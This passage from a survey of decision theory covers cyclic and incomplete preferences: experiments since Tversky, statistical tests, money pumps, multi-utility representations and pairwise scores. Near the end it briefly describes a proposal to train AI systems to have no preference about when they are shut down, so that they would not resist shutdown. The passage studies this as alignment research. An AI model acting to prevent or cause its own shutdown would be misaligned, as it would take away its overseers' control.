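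They also point out that new descriptions don't remove opportunities for exploitation. The man with the manuscript could borrow money from a loan shark, pay off the gang, and then commit a crime when the loan shark threatens to hurt him. He would most likely have the defence of duress, even though he in effect committed the crime to save his manuscript. A court could prevent this by refusing the defence to people who brought the threat on themselves, but that would require an even finer description of his act. The traveller in the money pump is still £3 poorer however we describe her tickets.

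Describing the outcomes more finely helps less with the other cases. Regret theory allows the self-torturer to mind having turned down money, but Quinn's puzzle arises for a man who cares only about how much money and pain he ends up with. In the spectrum argument, twenty years of pain hurt just as much whichever other pain we compare them with. Gallow doesn't describe the outcomes in his example more finely either, since a player who wins $100 has the same $100 whether or not the third box was available.

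## Experiments on cyclic choice

Psychologists and economists have also looked for cycles in the choices of real people. In an early experiment, students chose between pairs of hypothetical marriage partners, knowing how each rated on three criteria. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported that some of the choices were circular. He argued that we should expect cycles when people judge by several criteria, like the tenant who counted criteria. He concluded that in many economic situations a utility function does not describe people's preferences even approximately.

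Each student compared each pair only once, which makes the result hard to interpret. Three questions of this kind have eight possible sets of answers, two of which are cycles, so students who tossed a coin for every answer would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. An experimenter has to ask the same questions repeatedly to find out whether someone's preferences are really cyclic.

### Tversky's gambles

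Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, did this with five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as a black sector on a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to follow the threshold rule that produced a cycle among flats D, E and F, with the chance of winning in place of light and the prize in place of quiet. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

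Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a preliminary session. Tversky invited back the eight who usually took the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and usually chose e over a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between the options in each of the ten possible pairs 20 times. Six violated transitivity in their majority choices, and by Tversky's test the violation was statistically significant for five. One student chose a over b 15 times, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but chose e over a 17 times. In an interview afterwards, another student described the threshold rule accurately but did not think it could lead to intransitive choices.

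Tversky had selected the eight students most likely to choose in cycles, so we can't infer from the six who did that six people in eight would. The proportion who passed the preliminary test, eight in 18, isn't the right figure either, because someone who ranks the gambles b, c, d, e, a would also pass without choosing in cycles. In a separate session with 36 other students, 13 passed the test with these gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the differences in chance, and eight when he reduced the differences in prize. He was only trying to show that an experimenter can produce reliable cycles, and he noted that several earlier studies, including May's, had found no significant cycles.

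In his second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 students out of 36 and spaced the scores to suit the threshold that each seemed to use. On average, 30.7 per cent of the triples of applicants were intransitive. The threshold rule predicted 30.2 per cent, and the best-fitting transitive model 19.9 per cent. None of the students had noticed. One, on seeing the results, said he must have made a mistake, but when Tversky explained the threshold rule, he called it a reasonable way to choose. (The instructions may have encouraged it, since they said that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable.)

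### Preferences that waver

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so Tversky counted x as preferred to y if a person chose x more than half the time. Let P(x, y) be the probability that the person chooses x when offered x and y. *Weak stochastic transitivity* is the condition that if P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least 1/2, then P(x, z) is at least 1/2.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe someone who violates this condition without ever having a cyclic preference. A student meets his adviser three times a week. Each time he offers her two of three meeting places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She always picks the one closer to where she has been teaching that day, so her ranking depends on the day:

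| Day | Closest | Second | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | B | C |
| Wednesday | B | C | A |
| Friday | C | A | B |

She chooses A over B on Mondays and Fridays, B over C on Mondays and Wednesdays, and C over A on Wednesdays and Fridays. If the student offers each pair equally often on each day, she makes each of these three choices with probability 2/3, which violates weak stochastic transitivity. Her three days correspond to the three friends who voted on snacks.

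Regenwetter and colleagues therefore prefer a different condition, the *triangle inequality*:

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

Since P(x, z) = 1 − P(z, x), this is the same as

P(x, y) + P(y, z) + P(z, x) ≤ 2.

A ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices x over y, y over z and z over x. So if a person follows some ranking on every occasion, even a different one each time, the probabilities of these three choices can't add up to more than 2. This limit is called the triangle inequality. The adviser's probabilities add up to exactly 2, so she satisfies it. Another student's adviser chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time, which means he chooses C over A 30 per cent of the time. His choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce them. With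 up to five options, choice probabilities fit some mixture of rankings exactly when they satisfy the triangle inequality for every three options.

But people also make mistakes. The second adviser might rank A above B above C every day and give the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time for the first two pairs and 30 per cent of the time for the third. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use a similar example in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* to show that someone with one fixed ranking can violate the triangle inequality. Conversely, a person who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but gives the wrong answer a third of the time, has the same probabilities as the first adviser and so satisfies the inequality.

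An experimenter could tell this person from the first adviser by asking about all three pairs on the same day. The adviser would never answer in a cycle. The person with the cycle would answer in one whenever she got all three answers right or all three wrong, with probability 8/27 + 1/27 = 1/3. The choice probabilities don't show which answers came together. In a comment on the article by Regenwetter and colleagues, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum gives further examples of problems with both tests.

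### The reanalyses

Tversky used a standard chi-square test, which is unreliable when a person's choices break an inequality, because the closest transitive model then lies at the edge of what the inequality allows. Iverson and Falmagne corrected for this in 1985 and found that only one of his violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant.

Using the triangle inequality, Regenwetter and colleagues also found one significant violation among the eight students, but not from the student whose choices are given above. That student chose a over c 14 times, c over e 12 times and e over a 17 times, a total of 43 out of 60. A mixture of rankings would give at most 40 on average, and an excess of three could easily be luck. The student's choices also violate five other triangle inequalities by similarly small amounts, and the p-value for all six together is 0.34.

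Regenwetter and colleagues next examined 107 sets of pooled answers from earlier experiments, including May's. Twelve sets fell outside what a mixture of rankings allows, but only four significantly, which is about what we would expect by chance. However, pooling can hide cycles. Suppose a quarter of the people always choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and the rest rank the three options, with every order equally common. The three pooled probabilities then add to 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1.5 = 1.875, which satisfies the triangle inequality.

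Regenwetter and colleagues ran a better test by repeating Tversky's experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without preselecting them. Each student made every choice 20 times in each of three sets of gambles, which were an updated version of Tversky's, gambles of equal expected value, and gambles for prizes such as coffees or film rentals. Only two of the 54 resulting sets of choices violated the triangle inequalities significantly, which Regenwetter and colleagues consider no more than chance would produce. But both came from the same student, with p-values below 0.01, so it seems more likely that this student really chose in cycles than that both violations were due to chance.

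They also simulated 1,000 people whose choice probabilities violated the inequalities in random ways, and the test detected about 77 per cent of them. So the test would probably have caught many students with strong and steady cycles, but not those who often answered against their own cyclic preferences. *Risky decision making* reports that other recent attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern also failed. These results suggest that the pattern is rare among people who were not selected for it.

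Researchers still disagree about the evidence for cycles. Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models of Tversky's data in 2005 and found support for his conclusions, though Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out mixtures of rankings. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Butler and Pogrebna found evidence of cycles in 2018 using both conditions on choice probabilities. Birnbaum replied that changing rankings combined with mistakes could explain their results. Cycles may be more common in other species. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on food-hoarding grey jays and found that four of the 12 birds significantly violated the triangle inequalities.

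### Two models with the same frequencies

Asking each question more often would measure the choice probabilities more precisely, but it might not show whether the preferences behind them are transitive. In *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) prove that a large class of nontransitive preferences leads to exactly the same choice frequencies as a model in which every option has its own value.

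In that model, a *perturbed utility model*, a person in effect picks the probabilities with which she will choose each option. If option a has the value v(a) and she chooses it with probability p(a), she maximises

Σ v(a) p(a) − C(p),

where the sum covers all the options on the menu. C is a convex cost that depends on the whole list of probabilities p. It can represent a liking for variety or the effect of random influences on her choices. Fosgerau and Rehbeck call the model transitive because each option's value enters the sum separately.

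In the nontransitive model, the strength of her preference for an option may depend on the values of all the others. The equivalence requires that this dependence be continuous, and that she choose each option with a probability proportional to the strength of her preference for it. It also requires *cyclic monotonicity*, which despite its name has nothing to do with cyclic preferences. Suppose the options' values change in several steps, ending where they started. At each step, we multiply each option's change in value by the probability that she chooses it after the change, and add up the results. The total over all the steps must never be negative. For example, if we raise the value of one option by 1 and then lower it again, the total is her probability of choosing it at the higher value minus her probability of choosing it at the lower value. Raising an option's value therefore can't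 make her less likely to choose it.

Perturbed utility satisfies this condition. At each step, she could already have picked the probabilities she picks at the next step, so the ones she does pick must be at least as good for her. This gives one inequality for each step. When we add them up, each cost appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the costs cancel and leave the condition. For the converse, Fosgerau and Rehbeck use a theorem from convex analysis to construct a cost function that produces the required probabilities.

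Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each 90 per cent of the time. We could say that she has cyclic preferences, each nine times as strong in one direction as in the other. But we could also give all three options the same value and say that choosing A over B with probability p carries a penalty of (p − 0.9)². Since the values are equal, she minimises the penalty by choosing A 90 per cent of the time. Similar penalties for the other two pairs give the other two frequencies.

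No mixture of rankings could produce these choices, because the three probabilities add up to 2.7. So this model is transitive in a weaker sense than the one Regenwetter and colleagues test. The cycle in the example is now in the costs, which favour A over B, B over C and C over A. The theorem allows this because it doesn't require the costs for different pairs to be consistent with each other. If we required the cost for each pair to stay the same when the two options swap probabilities, she would choose one option more than half the time only if it had a higher value, so the majority cycle would be impossible. But we can't tell from the choice frequencies whether the costs are symmetrical in this way. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest using other evidence, such as decision times or brain imaging, although we would then need assumptions about how that evidence relates to preferences.

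### Evidence from response times

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use the time people take to choose. People generally choose faster when they have a strong preference, and make more mistakes when they are close to indifferent, so their mistakes tend to be slow. If cycles came only from mistakes, we would expect most cycles to include at least one slow choice.

Under Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' formal criterion, a person's choices reveal a preference for x over y if, for every possible deadline, she chose x at least as often as y among the answers she gave before it. The preference is strict if she also chose x more often for at least one deadline. If her choices meet this criterion at every step of a cycle, they conclude that her preferences are cyclic.

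Response times can rule out changing rankings, as well as mistakes, as the explanation of a cycle. Suppose that the options have utilities on each occasion, which may vary between occasions. The differences u(A) − u(B), u(B) − u(C) and u(C) − u(A) always add up to zero, so their averages do too and can't all be positive. But if a larger difference always means a faster answer, a revealed strict preference guarantees a positive average difference. So someone who reveals strict preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A can't have had a utility function on every occasion. Random mistakes don't affect this argument as long as they favour neither option on average.

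Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the criterion to two earlier experiments with gambles. In the first, 60 people made each of 20 choices 48 times. The criterion settled every step for an average of 21 per cent of the possible cycles, and 19 per cent of these were real cycles. In the second, 30 people in a brain scanner made each of ten choices 20 times. The criterion settled every step for 54 per cent of the possible cycles, and 14 per cent of these were real, with a range of zero to 50 per cent across participants.

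One participant in the second experiment made these choices:

- a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425, 65 per cent of the time;
- a 38 per cent chance of $425 over a 35 per cent chance of $450, 90 per cent of the time;
- a 35 per cent chance of $450 over a 41 per cent chance of $400, 60 per cent of the time.

This is a real cycle under the criterion. It runs in the opposite direction to Tversky's, since this participant gave up prize money for better odds in two small steps, then gave up the better odds to return to the original prize in a single choice. The same threshold rule would explain it if the participant compared prizes first and used the odds to choose between similar prizes.

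Alós-Ferrer and colleagues claim that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain such choices, but their claim depends on the assumption about speed. If the first adviser always answers after exactly two seconds, then before any longer deadline she has chosen A over B twice as often as B over A, and likewise for the other two steps. She therefore reveals a cycle by this criterion, although she has a ranking every day. She would avoid this result only if she took longer to answer when two places were almost equally close. There is plenty of evidence that close choices are slower on average, but the proof requires the same strict relationship between strength and speed in every choice.

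### Household spending

Some economists look for cycles in what people buy. If a household buys one basket of goods when it could have afforded another, they infer that it prefers the first. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) applies this idea to a survey of British family spending. The data contradict a model in which every household has a utility function, but support one that allows cycles of three or more baskets and only rules out preferring each of two baskets to the other. Youmbi also cites a 2018 study by Cherchye and colleagues in which more than 65 per cent of consumers in a Spanish survey failed a test of transitivity.

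These are real purchases rather than small laboratory gambles, but a household can't repeat the same purchase 20 times under the same conditions. If a family has a baby between two surveys, its purchases may violate transitivity even if its preferences form a ranking at all times. The Spanish figure therefore doesn't measure how many people have cyclic preferences.

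## Treating conflicting scores as incomparability

Majority rule gave the tenant a preference between each pair of flats, and the three preferences formed a cycle. She could instead follow the agreement rule and say that she has no preference when the scores conflict.

### Unanimous utility functions

The agreement rule uses a *multi-utility representation*, a set of utility functions such that x is at least as good as y exactly when every function assigns x at least as high a number as y. The tenant's set contains three functions, one for each criterion.

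Preferences of this kind cannot form a cycle. If x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then u(x) ≥ u(y) ≥ u(z) for every u in the set, so x is at least as good as z. If she strictly preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the last two preferences would make B at least as good as A, which contradicts the first. As before, the agreement rule leaves her with no preference between any two of the three flats.

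The converse also holds, as *Partial Representations of Orderings* (Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon, 2024) points out. If a person's preferences are transitive, and each option is at least as good as itself, the preferences have a multi-utility representation. To construct one, define a function for each option z that gives 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity every function that gives y a 1 also gives x a 1. If x isn't at least as good as y, the function for y gives y a 1 and x a 0.

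This works for infinite sets too, so even lexicographic preferences over infinitely precise levels of light have a multi-utility representation. But no list of functions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on would be long enough. If one were, we could squeeze each function into the range from 0 to 1 and add them up with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The total would be a single utility function, which these preferences can't have.

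The tenant may also have views about how the criteria compare. Suppose she is sure that a point of light matters at least as much as a point of location, and a point of location at least as much as a point of quiet, but can't say by how much. Her set then contains every weighted sum of the scores that respects this order. Three of these sums are enough to work out her preferences, because all the others are sums of positive multiples of them:

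| Flat | Light | Light + location | Light + quiet + location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 6 |

C never scores higher than A or B and sometimes scores lower, so she prefers both to C. A and B remain incomparable.

Treating conflicting scores as incomparability removes a cycle only if the person gives up some of the preferences in it. The traveller would have to withdraw at least two of her three preferences between cities. If she withdrew only her preference for Cardiff over Amsterdam, transitivity would still require her to find Amsterdam at least as good as Cardiff, so the two would not be incomparable. Giving up preferences may matter little to the tenant, who counted criteria for lack of a better method. But if the traveller is sure of all three preferences, calling the cities incomparable misdescribes her preferences.

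She also can't keep all three preferences and look for utility functions that respect them. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (Aryal, 2025) constructs, without using lotteries, the set of all utility functions that never contradict a person's stated preferences. For the traveller, every such function must satisfy u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C) ≥ u(A), so it gives the three cities the same number. Together, these functions would make her indifferent between the cities, which is different from finding them incomparable.

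Some people's choices may call for a theory that allows both incomplete preferences and cycles. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports signs of incomplete and intransitive preferences together in data on choice under uncertainty. Multi-utility models can account only for the incompleteness.

### Lotteries without completeness

The mathematician Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness was too strong an assumption to describe economic behaviour. According to *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025), he studied preferences over lotteries that may violate completeness but satisfy the other axioms of expected utility. He represented these preferences with a single utility function. Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that its expected value is higher for a strictly preferred lottery and equal for two lotteries between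 which the person is indifferent. Like the job seeker's counts, this function matches the preferences in one direction only. It can be used to find a lottery to which the person prefers no other, but not to tell which lotteries the person can't compare.

In 2004 Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, found a set of functions that matches the preferences in both directions. Their axioms are:

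- Transitivity, together with the requirement that each lottery be at least as good as itself.
- Independence, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
- Continuity: if L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on approach L, while M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on approach M, and each L in the sequence is at least as good as the corresponding M, then L is at least as good as M.

The prizes may be finite in number or form a compact metric space, such as all the amounts from £0 to £1,000. A person's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that she finds L at least as good as M if and only if

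expected u of L ≥ expected u of M, for every u in U.

The continuity axiom differs from the earlier one, which required some mixture of a better and a worse lottery to be exactly as good as a lottery between them. That requirement is too strong for someone with incomplete preferences. Suppose she ranks options only when her two scores agree. She prefers (3, 3) to (1, 2) and (1, 2) to (0, 0), but every mixture of (3, 3) and (0, 0) has two equal expected scores, so none is exactly as good as (1, 2).

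The new axiom still rules out the lexicographic tenant's preferences. She prefers any draw that gives some chance of the flat (2, 0), and otherwise the flat (1, 0), to the flat (1, 1). As that chance shrinks to zero, the draw approaches (1, 0), which she finds worse than (1, 1). Hausner keeps completeness and gives up continuity, whereas Dubra and colleagues do the reverse. Both give each option several utilities. Hausner compares these in order of priority, and Dubra and colleagues rank one option above another only when all the utilities agree.

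With finitely many prizes, we can see where the utility functions come from. We subtract the probabilities in M from those in L, prize by prize, and call the list of differences favourable if L is at least as good as M. By independence, whether L is at least as good as M depends only on this list, and a favourable list stays favourable when multiplied by a positive number. The sum of two favourable lists is also favourable. If L is at least as good as M, and L′ at least as good as M′, then an even mixture of L and L′ is at least as good as an even mixture of M and L′, which is at least as good as an even mixture of M and M′.

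The favourable lists therefore form a *convex cone*, a set that contains every positive multiple of its members and the sum of any two of them. Continuity makes the cone closed, so it includes its own boundary. A standard theorem of geometry then implies that a list belongs to the cone exactly when it satisfies a certain set of linear inequalities. Each inequality assigns a number to every prize and requires that these numbers, each multiplied by the difference in that prize's probability, sum to at least zero. This holds exactly when the expected value of the numbers is at least as high for L as for M, so each inequality's numbers form a utility function.

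A single expected utility function is unique except that we may multiply it by a positive number or add a constant. We can change a set of functions in more ways without changing the preferences it represents. For example, if two functions in the set both give L at least as high an expected value as M, so does their sum, so adding the sum to the set changes nothing. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, states that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they produce the same closed convex cone of functions. We build this cone by taking all positive multiples of the functions in a set, adding any constants, and then including all mixtures of the results and all limits of those mixtures. The three sums in the tenant's table produce the same cone as the full set of weightings they came from.

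Leonetti also answers a question that Dubra and colleagues left open, which is whether the theorem holds for lotteries that each have only finitely many possible prizes. With a suitable form of continuity, it holds if and only if the set of all prizes is countable.

### Telling incomparability from indifference

Someone who has no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them. We can often find out which by slightly improving one option. If she is indifferent between two tins of soup, taking a penny off either one will make her prefer it. But the woman with two job offers may still have no preference after the employer abroad adds £100 to the salary, even though she prefers the improved offer to the original.

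In the job example, A is the job abroad, A+ is the same job with the extra £100, and B is the job near her parents. If she were indifferent between A and B, then by transitivity she would prefer A+ to B, since she prefers A+ to A. She doesn't, so she isn't indifferent between A and B. The same pattern appears with the flats under the agreement rule. Raising flat A's score for light from 3 to 3.5 makes it a better flat, but flat B still has the better location, so the rule doesn't rank the improved flat above flat B.

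The argument relies on transitivity, which the coffee drinker's preferences violate. Suppose again that she notices only differences of more than 50 grains of sugar. She is indifferent between cups 200 and 160. If we replace cup 200 with cup 149, she notices the improvement, but she is still indifferent between cups 149 and 160. By the test above, cups 200 and 160 would count as incomparable, though she merely has an imperfect sense of taste.

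A second improvement shows that she was indifferent at the start. We go down from cup 149 to cup 98, which she prefers to cup 160. Two improvements are always enough when the threshold is fixed, because two noticeable improvements remove more than 100 grains, while a cup that seemed no better than the original can have at most 50 grains fewer. The job seeker, by contrast, may remain undecided after two rises of £100, or after ten. A very large rise might settle the question, but that wouldn't show that she had been indifferent at the start.

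### Which options she may choose

An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and *maximal* if the person prefers nothing else there to it. For someone with complete preferences, the two are the same. Under the agreement rule, all three flats are maximal but none is optimal. Under majority rule, none is maximal, because the tenant prefers another flat to each. Treating the flats as incomparable therefore lets her choose one without preferring another to it, though it gives her no basis for choosing among them.

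The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, under which she may choose an option only if it is best under at least one utility function in her set. A is best for light, B for location and C for quiet, so all three pass. A further flat, G, that scores 1.9 on every criterion would be maximal, since each of the other flats scores only 1 on something. But G isn't best under any weighted average of the scores. Its average is always 1.9, while the averages of A, B and C have a mean of 2 whatever the weights, so at least one is 2 or more.

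A lottery shows why Levi's rule excludes G. A lottery with equal chances of A, B and C has an expected score of 2 on every criterion, so the tenant would prefer it to G. Evren proves that, for the preferences he studies, an option is maximal exactly when it is best under some function in the set, provided the menu includes every lottery over its options. The two rules can select different options when the menu contains only the flats.

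The result of Levi's rule also depends on which set of functions we use. A flat H that scores 2.1 on every criterion is best when the criteria have equal weights, with a total of 6.3 against 6 for the others. It isn't best on any one criterion, so the rule would exclude it if the set contained only the three separate scores. Yet those three functions represent the same preferences as the set of all their weighted averages, and with that set the rule would allow H.

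Using all the averages solves this problem but creates another, because some of them give a criterion no weight. If all the weight is on light, a flat with scores (3, 1, 1) ties with A for best, even though A is quieter and otherwise just as good. Evren therefore requires every function in the set to give a strictly preferred option a higher number, so any option that is best under one of them is also maximal.

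It isn't obvious that the tenant should reject G. She may want a flat with no serious faults, and the draw she is supposed to prefer would leave her with a flat that scores 1 on some criterion. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, mention that an incomplete ranking can represent the preferences a person is confident about, and that someone with several utility functions in mind may want to choose cautiously. A simple cautious rule is to rank flats by their lowest score, which is 1.9 for G and 1 for each of the first three flats.

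This rule ranks every pair of flats or calls them tied, and it never reverses a preference on which the scores agree. But it may compare one flat's light with another's quiet, so it needs scores in comparable units. If the tenant can make such comparisons, she may not have needed to treat the flats as incomparable.

### A pump against incomplete preferences

Suppose the tenant has reserved flat A with £100 off the first month's rent (A+). She has no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A without the discount. An agent offers to swap A+ for B, and she agrees because she doesn't prefer A+. He then offers to swap B for A at the full rent, and she agrees because she doesn't prefer B. She ends up with A, although she could have kept A+.

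Unlike the traveller, she could have refused either swap without acting against any preference. The pump shows only that she might lose £100 if choosing either option is acceptable whenever she has no preference between them. *Money-Pump Arguments* nevertheless uses a pump of this kind to defend completeness.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that the tenant can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, she refuses A, because A is worse than A+. She doesn't prefer A to B, so refusing leaves her no worse off by her own standards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this objection and adds that Petersen developed it into a formal rule for making a series of choices that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

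If she knows what offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive, the policy never makes her act against a preference. If it did, it would forbid her to take x, because x is worse than some w she turned down earlier, and leave her with y, although she prefers x to y. By transitivity, y is also worse than w. But she could have foreseen that turning down w would leave her with only x and y, both worse than w, so she would not have turned it down.

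The traveller can't use this proof because her strict preferences are not transitive. Her plan to refuse every offer went against one of those preferences, whereas the tenant's policy determines a choice only where the tenant has no preference.

One might still object, as Gustafsson did to the traveller's plan, that a past decision is a sunk cost. When the agent offers the tenant A, she can't get A+ back, so on this view accepting A is rational and the possible loss remains. The objection is weaker here, since she has no present reason to accept A either. It would also be strange to let her decide by tossing a coin but not by considering what she gave up.

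Following the policy isn't equivalent to having complete preferences. After giving up A+ for B, she refuses A, but in an unrelated choice she might have taken A over B. A single utility function that explained all these choices would have to rank B at least as high as A+ and A at least as high as B. It would then rank A at least as high as A+, but she prefers A+ to A.

Thornley concludes more broadly that there are no coherence theorems, in the sense of theorems showing that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to end up with something worse than she could have had. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about losses, and the theorems that are either concern only beliefs or assume complete preferences. An agent who would pay at every step of a cycle will provably lose money, and some people would call that result a coherence theorem. But it rules out only cycles, and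 preferences without cycles may still be incomplete.

### Committees and contracts

The AI researcher John Wentworth had defended incomplete preferences earlier, in the post *Why Subagents*. He imagines an agent who prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and a pizza with both toppings to either alone, but who will not swap either single topping for the other. We can think of this agent as a committee of two, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms, each of whom can veto a swap.

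Any transitive preferences over finitely many options have a committee like this, which is another name for a multi-utility representation. The members need not match the person's own criteria. Two members are enough for the three incomparable flats, one who ranks them A, B, C and another who ranks them C, B, A. Wentworth's main example is a market, which as a whole makes no trade that leaves one of its traders worse off. Its preferences can depend on which traders have become rich so far, so a single utility function need not describe them.

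A committee that refuses every swap it doesn't prefer would avoid the agent's pump by keeping A+. But if the tenant starts with A and can reach A+ only through B, the same rule stops her from ever getting the discount.

Thornley wants to train AI systems to have such gaps between being shut down sooner and later, so that they have no preference between the two even if one becomes slightly better or worse. The hope is that these systems would then not give up anything to prevent or cause their own shutdown.

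That proposal led Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell to work out the case against incomplete preferences in *Why Not Subagents?*. Two friends, named after them, share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get a few random offers to exchange their pizza, and each can veto an exchange. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. This is the same pattern as A+, A and B in the small-improvement test. John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy.

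Wentworth and Lorell suggest a contract in which each friend gives up one of these vetoes with a certain probability. Anchovy becomes more likely when John gives up his veto and less likely when David gives up his, so they can set the two probabilities to leave the chance of anchovy unchanged. Suppose the chances of mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni would otherwise have been 30, 40 and 30 per cent, and the contract changes them to 20, 40 and 40. David's expected utility rises from 2.1 to 2.2 and John's from 1.9 to 2.0.

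The friends do worse than they could if neither gives up his veto. If both give up their vetoes, their joint preferences become complete, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences of this kind are unstable, because the people or systems that have them gain by agreeing to complete them, but they don't claim to have a rigorous proof. The friends must expect the same offers, and they oddly look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

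The friends could also have gained by looking ahead while trading. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so if they know that pepperoni will be on offer once they have anchovy, they can plan to make both exchanges. David will be tempted to veto the second exchange, so the two friends may need a contract to hold him to the plan. A single person with David's and John's utilities as her two criteria doesn't need one, because she has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni and can make the second exchange without acting against her preferences.

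But the offers are random, so she may not know whether she will be able to exchange anchovy for pepperoni. Suppose she will get that chance with probability p, and will take it if she does. By John's utilities, exchanging mushroom for anchovy is then worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, compared with 2 for keeping mushroom. By David's, it is worth 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p, compared with 1. If p is more than 1/2, the exchange is better by both criteria and she makes it. If p is 0.4, she goes from 2 to 1.8 by John's utilities and from 1 to 2.6 by David's, so she has no preference and may keep the mushroom pizza.

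It may seem that she should make the exchange even then. She will end up either with pepperoni, which she prefers to mushroom, or with anchovy, which is no worse by her own standards. But the general principle behind this thought leads straight back to a cycle, as a similar principle did for the coffee drinker. Suppose the colour of a ball decides which pizza she gets:

| | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
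| Draw 1 | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| Draw 2 | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Draw 3 | Anchovy | Mushroom | Pepperoni |

Draw 1 gives her something better than draw 2 if the ball is red, and something incomparable if it is white or blue. Draw 2 is better than draw 3 only if the ball is white, and draw 3 is better than draw 1 only if it is blue. If she always preferred a draw that is sometimes better and never worse, her preferences between the draws would form a cycle. Comparing expected utilities avoids the cycle, because all three draws have the same expected utility by each criterion when the colours are equally likely.

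Both positions are partly right. Suppose she compares whole plans at the start, including plans that involve a coin toss, and picks a maximal one. With finitely many offers and pizzas, that plan also maximises some weighted average of her two utilities, much as in Evren's result. For example, if p is 0.4 and she keeps the mushroom pizza, she acts like someone who gives John's utilities more than eight times the weight of David's. Her behaviour within one series of offers therefore fits a single utility function, as Wentworth and Lorell would expect. But she may act on different weights in the next series, so her preferences need not be complete. Including more of her future choices in one plan leaves her less room to change the weights.

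## Numerical representations that allow cycles

If the traveller is sure of all three preferences in her cycle, we can still describe them exactly with numbers, as long as we attach the numbers to pairs of cities instead of single cities.

### Scores for pairs

A *pairwise score* φ(x, y) measures how strongly a person prefers x to y. It is positive if she prefers x, negative if she prefers y and zero if she is indifferent. We also require that φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x), so that her preference for x over y is as strong as her dispreference for y against x. Mathematicians call such a score *skew-symmetric*. The traveller's scores could be:

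| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Bangkok | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cardiff | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Youmbi credits the economist Wayne Shafer with showing in 1974 that numbers can represent intransitive preferences in this way. An ordinary utility function is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). A table of scores has this form exactly when

φ(x, z) = φ(x, y) + φ(y, z)

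for every three options. If the condition holds, we can pick any option o and define u(x) as φ(x, o). Then φ(x, y) = φ(x, o) + φ(o, y) = u(x) − u(y). The traveller's table fails, because φ(A, B) + φ(B, C) is 2 but φ(A, C) is −1.

A table like this can describe any complete preferences, with 1 for each preference, −1 for its reverse and 0 for indifference. It therefore contains no more information than a list of the preferences. Pairwise scores become useful when we have a theory of where they come from, or of how the scores for some pairs determine the scores for others.

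### Fishburn's theory for lotteries

Fishburn, who thought that reasonable people sometimes have cyclic preferences, developed such a theory for lotteries. To compare lotteries p and q, we draw one outcome from each independently, look up the score for that pair of outcomes, and average over all the possible draws:

φ(p, q) = Σ p(a) q(b) φ(a, b).

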